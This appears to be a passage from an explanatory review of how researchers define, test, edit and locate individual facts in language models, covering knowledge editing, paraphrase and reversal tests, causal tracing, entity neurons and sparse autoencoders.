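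P(job) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> P(job | school = *u*) × P(school = *u*)

Suppose that after an edit the Bayesian model assigns a 95% probability to Camila having studied at an architecture school and 5% to her having studied at a law school. If 80% of architecture graduates and 2% of law graduates are architects, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 76%. The edited language model should assign roughly the same probability.

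Hase and colleagues prepared 5,000 test edits. The Bayesian model treated each edit as strong new evidence, for example as 1,000 extra sentences stating the new fact. The table shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's, before and after editing. The last column covers only edits that should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as what the person's job is.

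| Question | All edits | Edits that should change a dependent answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A possibly dependent fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

If the unit is a single triple, these edits are almost perfect, because the model gives the new answer and facts about other subjects have barely changed. But nearly every edit in the last column failed if the unit also includes probable consequences. For example, Hase and colleagues changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In their artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change.

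The model was also inconsistent across different statements of the same fact. It accepted the new sentence about Coates's education but not the same sentence followed by "is true". Much of this incoherence predated the editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model was small and lacked some basic logical abilities, and that a larger one might do better. They also tried only one editing method, so the 1% is not a reliable estimate for current commercial models.

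The Bayesian answers are exact because Hase and colleagues decided in advance which relations depend on which. They had to choose which consequences belonged to a fact before they could measure whether an edit changed the right ones. With real facts, someone has to make the same choice without a complete list of dependencies.

### Naming what stays fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, propose that an editor should specify which existing facts to hold fixed. They call these facts the deduction anchor. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. Let *K* be what the model knows before the edit, *E* the edit, *A* the anchor, and *B* an operation that adds all the consequences of a set. Then

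editing boundary = *B*(*A* ∪ *E*)

facts to erase: *D* = {*p* in *K* : not-*p* is in *B*(*A* ∪ *E*)}

knowledge after the edit: *K*′ = *B*((*K* without *D*) ∪ *E*)

In the last two lines, the editor erases whatever the boundary contradicts, adds the edit and derives the consequences again. This works only if the remaining facts don't imply anything the boundary contradicts.

Suppose a model contains only two facts about a family: Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. It also contains the rule that a husband's children are his wife's children, from which it derives that Wyatt is Camila's child. A developer wants to change that conclusion to "Wyatt is not Camila's child" while keeping the rule.

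| Facts held fixed | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The marriage and the father both stay, and they imply again that Wyatt is Camila's child |
| The marriage | Xavier is no longer Wyatt's father |
| The father | Xavier is no longer Camila's husband |
| Both | They contradict the edit |

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that earlier work implicitly chose one of the two extremes. Most studies held nothing fixed, while the ripple-effect tests by Cohen and colleagues held fixed everything that didn't directly conflict with the edit. For edits like this one, both choices lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

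They prove that a workable anchor exists for such edits, but the proof doesn't identify the right one. It goes through the known facts in an arbitrary order and keeps each one consistent with the edit and with the facts already kept. The model therefore keeps either the marriage or the father, whichever comes first on the list, and loses the other.

A language model can't give high probability to two conflicting answers at once, so Liu, Yu and colleagues expected a badly specified edit to make the model less certain. They tested this through prompts, without changing the weights. They told models, falsely, that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less confident in their answers.

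Their practical solution is to describe an event instead of listing the anchor. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn 15,157 edits from CounterFact into short stories about possible events. In one of them, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. The story makes clear that she used to play the violin, which a bare triple giving the piano as her instrument would leave open. Models were generally more certain of their answers when the prompt contained these descriptions instead of single facts.

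Changing the weights to match an event was harder. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on questions about the events, using an automatic score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the description. The unedited model scored 0.35. Four existing editing methods, which received each event as a set of triples, scored between 0.34 and 0.44. Their own method, Self-Edit, which trains the model on questions and answers it has written about the event, scored 0.52. Putting the description in the prompt scored 0.74, but this fell to 0.50 with 59 descriptions in the prompt, while Self-Edit stayed at 0.52.

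The edited model was poor at distinguishing questions that the event description answered from those it didn't. One in five questions, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised, had no answer in the description. After Self-Edit, the model answered "I don't know" to only 32% of these, and 70% of its "I don't know" answers were to questions that did have an answer. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the questions and labelled which ones were unanswerable, so the results depend partly on those labels.

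An event description helps most when something has happened. A model can infer from "Camila and Xavier divorced in March" that Xavier used to be Camila's husband, and nothing in the sentence implies a change to Wyatt's parents. The sentence doesn't establish where Wyatt lives now or whether Camila has changed her surname, and Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions without enough detail don't settle such questions. A request to remove private information usually involves no event. If Camila asks a developer to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt is her child, the family hasn't changed, and the developer still has to choose whether to remove the marriage, the identity of Wyatt's father, or both.

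## Testing whether the model knows the fact

Whether a model counts as knowing that Camila is married to Xavier depends on which questions the tester asks and how many the model must answer correctly. A model may answer "Who is Camila's husband?" correctly but fail on "Who is Camila married to?" or "Who is Xavier's wife?"

### One wording or many

Many tests follow LAMA, a collection of facts that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned into fill-in-the-blank sentences in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote one template for each Wikidata relation, always leaving the object blank, and accepted only one-word answers. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts and among its top ten for about 60%. Accepting any top-ten ranking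 would therefore nearly double the number of facts the model is counted as knowing.

Petroni and colleagues argued that testing with one template gives a lower bound on what the model knows, because another wording might get the right answer. However, some right answers are lucky guesses. A program that always gives the most common object for a relation, whatever the subject, scores 22.0% on the same facts.

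Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how much wording affects a model's answers in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their ParaRel collection has 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". BERT-large had to choose only among possible objects of the relation, which made the task easier. It was right for 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. Two wordings of the same fact produced the same answer 61.1% of the time. Consistency doesn't show knowledge, though, since a program that always gives the relation's most common object is perfectly consistent.

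Testers can also vary the language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extends ParaRel's method to other languages, comparing a model's answers to several templates for one relation. A model could be consistent within English and within Spanish but give different answers in the two languages. A developer who checks a removal only in English treats the fact as an English statement, and may miss that the model still names Xavier in Spanish.

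### Five paraphrases and three rules

Suppose a tester asks about Camila's husband in five ways, and the model has an independent 80% chance of being right each time. The chance that it "knows" the fact depends on the rule:

at least one right: 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 99.97%

at least three right: 10 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 94.2%

all five right: 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 32.8%

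A model's answers to different wordings are rarely independent, since a model that has never seen the fact will probably fail on all of them. The table shows other possibilities, all with an average accuracy of 80%.

| How the five answers are related | At least one | Majority | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.97% | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| Always all right or all wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |
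| An even mix of the two cases above | 90.0% | 87.1% | 56.4% |
| One wording always fails, the other four always work | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The choice of rule matters less when answers tend to be right or wrong together. The last row shows that a single bad paraphrase can ruin the score under the strictest rule, so testers need to check their paraphrases.

The right rule for deciding whether a model knows a fact depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who has removed private information should worry if even one wording of a question gets the model to reveal it. Someone who relies on the model for facts wants it to answer correctly however they phrase the question.

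In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on original and paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed with 92–98% of the results. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, and 38.4% when its answer was chosen by majority vote across the wordings.

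The results for individual questions were much less stable. The grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Factual questions could also be graded "not attempted", so some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no attempt. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, the two grades differed on 21.8% of questions, but only 9.1% of the original answers and 6.8% of the majority answers were right. At least a quarter of the differences therefore didn't involve a right answer.

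### Recall and recognition

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could give the missing answer when shown the article's text up to that point, a median of 100 words, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without that text, two asking for the club and two asking for the band. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

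By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models could reason in writing before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failure rate fell to 11–12%.

The scoring rules could produce much of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article's text. It will pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. The distinction still helps predict which facts the models can recover by thinking. Among facts they couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those they had encoded and 5–20% of the rest.

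Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, but these tests compared the overall distribution of scores under two phrasings. That distribution can stay the same even when many individual answers change, if about as many facts change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The result therefore may not contradict the findings of Faghih and colleagues.

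They also asked each question in multiple-choice form, with three wrong options. This tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing it. A model that guesses independently each time has about a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight four-option questions right, but a 36% chance if the questions are true/false. Testers who use true/false questions therefore need a stricter threshold or more questions.

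### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned that Camila's husband is Xavier often can't say who Xavier's wife is, though a person could. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, each fact was worded in 30 ways, and all wordings of a fact kept the name and description in the same order.

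| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For facts stated with the name first, the researchers also checked the probability the model assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than the probability of a random name from the training data. Larger models, more training data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

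Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. GPT-4's training to protect personal information may have lowered the second figure, but Llama models without such training were also much better at identifying the parent than the child.

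GPT-4 has no trouble reversing a statement that appears in the prompt, but it has difficulty reversing facts that it has to retrieve from its weights. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. Their remedy is to train on each text a second time in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

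The reversal curse could mean that a marriage is two facts to a model, or one fact that is hard to recall from Xavier's side. Calderon and colleagues favour the second view, concluding that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of reverse questions. With multiple-choice answers, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested.

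The multiple-choice results also have a simpler explanation. If the question is who played their first gig at the Boardwalk and one option is Oasis, the model can answer using only the direction it learned, from the band to its first venue.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for a shared representation inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They used methods that train a model to fill in hidden words. On a simple artificial dataset, these methods raised accuracy on reversed facts to nearly 100% if the hidden words sometimes included the entity that the reverse question asks for, but accuracy was 0% if they never did.

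They then compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse. The activations were far apart, although they should be close together if the two shared one representation. They also found no simple, consistent change in activations from a fact to its reverse. In one kind of model, a linear classifier couldn't distinguish this change from the change between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the models had stored each fact and its reverse separately. However, the evidence comes from small models, and a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection.

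A tester should treat the two directions of a fact as separate items until a test shows otherwise. A model that can't name Camila's husband may still be able to name Xavier's wife.

### Answers that a model never gives

A model may also contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a question and a method for scoring possible answers, they form every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate

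*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The study compared external scores, which use the probabilities of the model's words, with an internal score from a linear classifier that reads the model's activations. The classifier was trained on other questions so that it couldn't learn the answers to the test questions. The test had about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers.

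One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two right and four wrong answers to compare, and therefore eight pairs:

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
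| Internal classifier | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Whether this counts as the model's knowledge is debatable, because it takes an outside classifier to find it. The result still matters for removal, because even 1,000 wrong answers don't prove that the information is gone. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge might emerge with the right prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so their experiment can't rule this out.

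*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's answer to a question asked alone with its answer to the same question inside a longer request. The paper treats one right and one wrong answer as a retrieval failure, and two wrong answers as a gap in knowledge. Results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest that two wrong answers are not enough to show such a gap.

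Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect a model's answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, counted a fact as known only if a model correctly answered both a question and a paraphrase. Llama 3.2 3B met this standard for 313 of 1,500 questions. They then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns, and the model accepted it for 300 of the 313.

In a separate, controlled comparison, they asked the original question again after 46 such failures. The model was right in 16 cases when the whole conversation remained in the prompt, and in 42 when they replaced it with just the question and a neutral acknowledgement. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so a wrong answer after an argument is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. The effect varied between models, and for the Qwen and DeepSeek models it wasn't statistically significant after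 correction for multiple tests.

### How precise the answer has to be

If a model gives the right year for Wyatt's birth but the wrong day, it is unclear whether to count his birth date as known. Calderon and colleagues put answers that are correct at a different level of detail in a separate category and leave them out of the score. Ellinger and Groh (2026) give such answers partial credit in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*.

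They asked models for the birth and death dates of well-known people. Ministral 3 3B was right 38.4% of the time. When they cut its more precise answers down to the year, the same answers were right 74.5% of the time. Accuracy alone would therefore reward vague answers, so they also score how much an answer narrows things down. If a correct answer covers a period of *w* years, it scores

log(1000 / *w*) / log(365,000)

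The formula gives a correct answer a score of 1 for an exact day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade, 0.18 for a century and 0 for a span of 1,000 years. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and no answer scores 0.

Under this rule, a model that is sure of the year should give the day only if it is more than 77% confident of the day. If *p* is the probability that the day is right, the expected score for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 0.54 for giving only the year when *p* is above 0.77. Ellinger and Groh trained models to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of their own 20 attempts agreed on. On dates, this training raised Ministral's average score from −0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.15 for always cutting answers down to the year.

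The level of detail matters for removal too. A model that no longer gives Wyatt's exact birthday may still give the month and year. Whoever requested the removal has to say whether that is acceptable.

### What philosophers mean by "knows"

All these tests depend on some idea of what it means to know a fact. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model.

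| Definition of knowledge | What a tester would have to check |
|---|---|
| True belief that fits with other beliefs | The model is confident in the fact and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | The model is confident in the fact, and its answer rests on training text that states the fact or on sound reasoning |
| A basic state that we can't analyse further | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge, if someone can identify such a store |
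| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | The model reached its answer because it was aiming at the truth, and not by guessing |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | The model is usually right about the fact and its relevant consequences |

LAMA checks only that a statement is true and that the model produces it. Even the first definition requires more than this, since it also covers consequences and contradictions. Nobody can check everything that follows from a fact, so testers have to use a sample. Hase and colleagues wrote about models' beliefs in their 2021 paper partly because of the second definition. They thought it was harder to show that a model's belief is justified than to show that the model has it.

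Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue was popular with both groups, although it is among the hardest to test. When asked whether language models know things today, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

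Fierro and colleagues show that a model can meet some of these definitions and not others for the same fact. When they tested Llama 3 8B, it correctly answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but that mammals don't lay eggs. The answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't meet the first definition. It meets the second, because it could give a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals. It also meets the last, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and rarely leads to a wrong prediction.

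## Looking for the fact inside the model

If a model stored Camila's marriage in one identifiable place, researchers might be able to define a single fact by its location, whatever questions a tester asks. They have found neurons, layers and other internal parts that matter for particular facts, but the kind of part they find depends a good deal on how they search.

### The parts of a model

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, has 28 layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it:

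*h<sub>l</sub>* = *h*<sub>*l*−1</sub> + *a<sub>l</sub>* + *m<sub>l</sub>*

Here *h<sub>l</sub>* is the list after layer *l*. The layer's attention part contributes *a<sub>l</sub>*, which carries information from other tokens. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contributes *m<sub>l</sub>* and works on each token separately.

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each with two sets of weights. The first set determines the neuron's activation, which is how strongly it responds to the list. The MLP then multiplies the neuron's second set of weights by the activation and adds the result to the list.

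*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to see an MLP as a store of facts. In one, each neuron is an entry that responds to a pattern by supplying an output. In the other, the pattern of activations across the whole layer looks up an entry, so a single neuron takes part in many entries. Someone who holds the second view wouldn't expect to find a neuron for Camila's marriage.

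To learn what a part of the model does, researchers change its activation while the model processes a text. They set the activation to zero, increase it or replace it with a value from another text. If the model then stops naming Xavier as Camila's husband, that part matters for the answer. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends with the experiment.

### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

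In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues searched for neurons that express one particular fact. They used several paraphrases of the fact to find neurons that contributed to the right answer. They then checked that the model expressed the fact more strongly when they strengthened these neurons and less strongly when they suppressed them.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It requires three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its internal states. They then add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows which building the prompt is about. In the last run they keep the noise but restore some of the original states. The effect of restoring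 a state is

tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored state) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring a state brings the probability back to 0.5, that state carries much of the information the model needs. Restoring one layer's MLP output usually does little, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten. The method can therefore locate a region of the model but not an individual neuron.

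On average, the largest MLP effects are in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the same region in newer models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

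An average over many facts doesn't locate any one of them, though. When Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. They tried only a few facts, but the peak layer varied similarly for others. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), the average peak for a Qwen3 model was at layer 8 before it was trained to follow instructions and layer 14 afterwards.

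### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that each respond to one entity, such as a person or place, whatever the prompt says about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

They studied 200 popular entities, from Barack Obama to *Toy Story*, in seven models. For each entity they used prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name and compared it with the neuron's usual activation on 399 general prompts. Let *z* be the difference in standard deviations. The stability score is

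*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

The score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. However, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can seem consistent by chance. A neuron with *z* values of 10 and 12 scores 121. Another with values of 4.0 and 4.1 responds much less strongly but scores about 328, because its two values happen to be close.

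The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the candidate cells were in the first six of 28 layers. To test whether the model needs these cells, the researchers multiplied their activations by a negative number. At a factor of −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test, which required a substantial loss of knowledge about the matching entity without a general breakdown.

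They also tested whether activating an entity's cell is enough to recover knowledge about that entity. They replaced the entity's name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X an internal state averaged over many entities. They then set the entity's cell to the activation it has when the name is present, or to a stronger version of it. The model had a right answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 of 262 questions when they included the real name. Injecting the right cell recovered the answer for 63.3% of those 109 questions. Using the average state alone and injecting another entity's cell each recovered 1.8%.

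The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried nine injection strengths for each entity and reported the best result. Still, the gap is large, and one neuron was nearly always as good as several. By a separate measure, 74 of the 131 entities passed with one neuron and 75 with up to five.

These neurons seem to respond to more than one written form of a name. The search mostly returned the same neuron for misspellings of Obama's name, for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. After instruction training, 190 of the 200 entities still had the same top neuron.

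But in the published list, Madrid also shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activation, so these neurons may respond to that word. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed the suppression test, so suppressing their shared neuron impairs recall of both.

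The effects were also weaker in other models. In Qwen3-8B, only 42 entities qualified for the injection test, and injecting the right cell helped less consistently than in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives results for the other model families, each tested on the same 200 entities.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
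| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

### Searches tend to return the unit they hold fixed

Dai and colleagues kept the fact the same and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues kept the entity the same and varied the attribute. In both cases the search favours neurons that stay active while something else changes, so it tends to return the kind of unit that the researchers held fixed. The same would apply to Camila:

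| Held fixed | Varied | Prompts | What the search tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | The wording | "Camila's husband is", "Camila is married to" | Neurons for this marriage |
| The entity | The attribute | "The job of Camila", "The birthplace of Camila" | Neurons for Camila |
| The relation | The person | "The husband of Camila", "The husband of Ana" | Neurons for husbands in general |

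The search always produces a top-ranked neuron, but that neuron may fail the later tests, and in Llama and Mistral most did. The injection results are therefore good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B has neurons that give access to many facts about an entity. They don't show that the entity is the model's basic unit, because the same model could also have neurons for single facts or for relations.

In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared entities and relations directly. They repeated causal tracing but added noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. The important sites moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. We would expect roughly this result if the method traces whatever information the noise removed.

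They then edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from each side. If a triple were one unit inside the model, it shouldn't matter which side they edited from. The table shows the percentage of ROME edits that worked.

| Model and side edited | Worked on entity tests | Worked on relation tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, relation | 27.9% | 99.99% |
| GPT-2 XL, entity | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-J, relation | 31.0% | 100% |
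| GPT-J, entity | 99.99% | 91.4% |

Edits to the relation barely carried over to the entity tests, while edits to the entity mostly carried over to the relation tests. Wei and colleagues conclude that models represent entities and relations separately. The results are evidence against treating a triple as one indivisible item in these two models. They are weaker evidence that the models store entities and relations separately, because an edit can also fail to carry over if it changes only how the model responds to certain prompts.

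*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the whole field. Most editing research concerns facts because a triple is a clear unit to change and has a clear answer to check. The sites researchers find may therefore reflect this choice of task rather than how transformers learn in general.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

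If causal tracing showed where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at various layers, and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger.

The tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

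ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. The rate averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

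They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up at others. An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. When unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", signs of South Africa first appear among its likely next words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the answer to Germany, "Germany" is already the top word at layer 24. The edit therefore changed the answer, but the new answer appeared at an earlier layer than the old one had.

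Some later work is more favourable to localization. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), papers on editing and unlearning report that choosing parts by localization works far better than choosing at random. Its explanation is that the MLP parts involved in recalling facts tend to stay in place during further training. Hase and colleagues found that always using a good layer works better than following the trace for each fact, but the two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, since both strategies can be better than a random choice.

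A comparison in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that selecting which layers to edit can have only a small advantage over a simple rule, such as always editing the last three. On Gemma 3, basic edit success was 94.8% with that rule, 95.2% when the researchers chose layers by causal tracing, and 96.0% when they chose layers separately for each input. The differences were larger on a finer test of whether the edit generalised, with scores of 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% in the same order.

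For a developer, the safest approach is to try several layers and measure the results, as Park and Jo did even after tracing had identified roughly the right region. Finding a fact is easier if the designers give the model a separate memory, which ordinary language models don't have. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), a model with such a memory relied mainly on one part of it for each fact, with a weight of 0.93 to 0.98. Interfering with a different part left recall intact.

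### Features as units

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

activation ≈ constant + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

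Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is how active that feature is. On any given text, *f* is zero for most features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that people can understand, such as "Albert Einstein".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features are a model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, mainly on GPT-2 Small.

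Small autoencoders were incomplete. For example, one with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 had nothing similar. Adding such missing features to a smaller autoencoder generally helped it reconstruct the model's activations.

Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their features can often be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It broke the Einstein feature down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The breakdown is approximate, since the second autoencoder explained about 55% of the variation in the directions.

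This happens partly because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to cover them, but a blue square then activates two. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. A larger autoencoder may therefore learn "blue square" as one feature even though colour and shape vary independently. Similarly, Einstein can be one item or several properties, depending on how many features the researcher allows. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

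Even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features if they start from different random points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features match. But Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better designs are much more consistent. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and found an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions.

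In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if their similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. The features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them made little difference to the model's predictions. As a group, these features covered much the same region of the model's activations in each autoencoder, although the autoencoders divided that region differently.

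These replies show that many features are more than accidents of training. They don't answer the objection about size, because both studies measured consistency between autoencoders with the same number of features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept that the right level of detail depends on which concepts the researcher wants to explain. They also found that the features contributing most to the activations tend to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so a list of only clear examples could easily give too good an impression.

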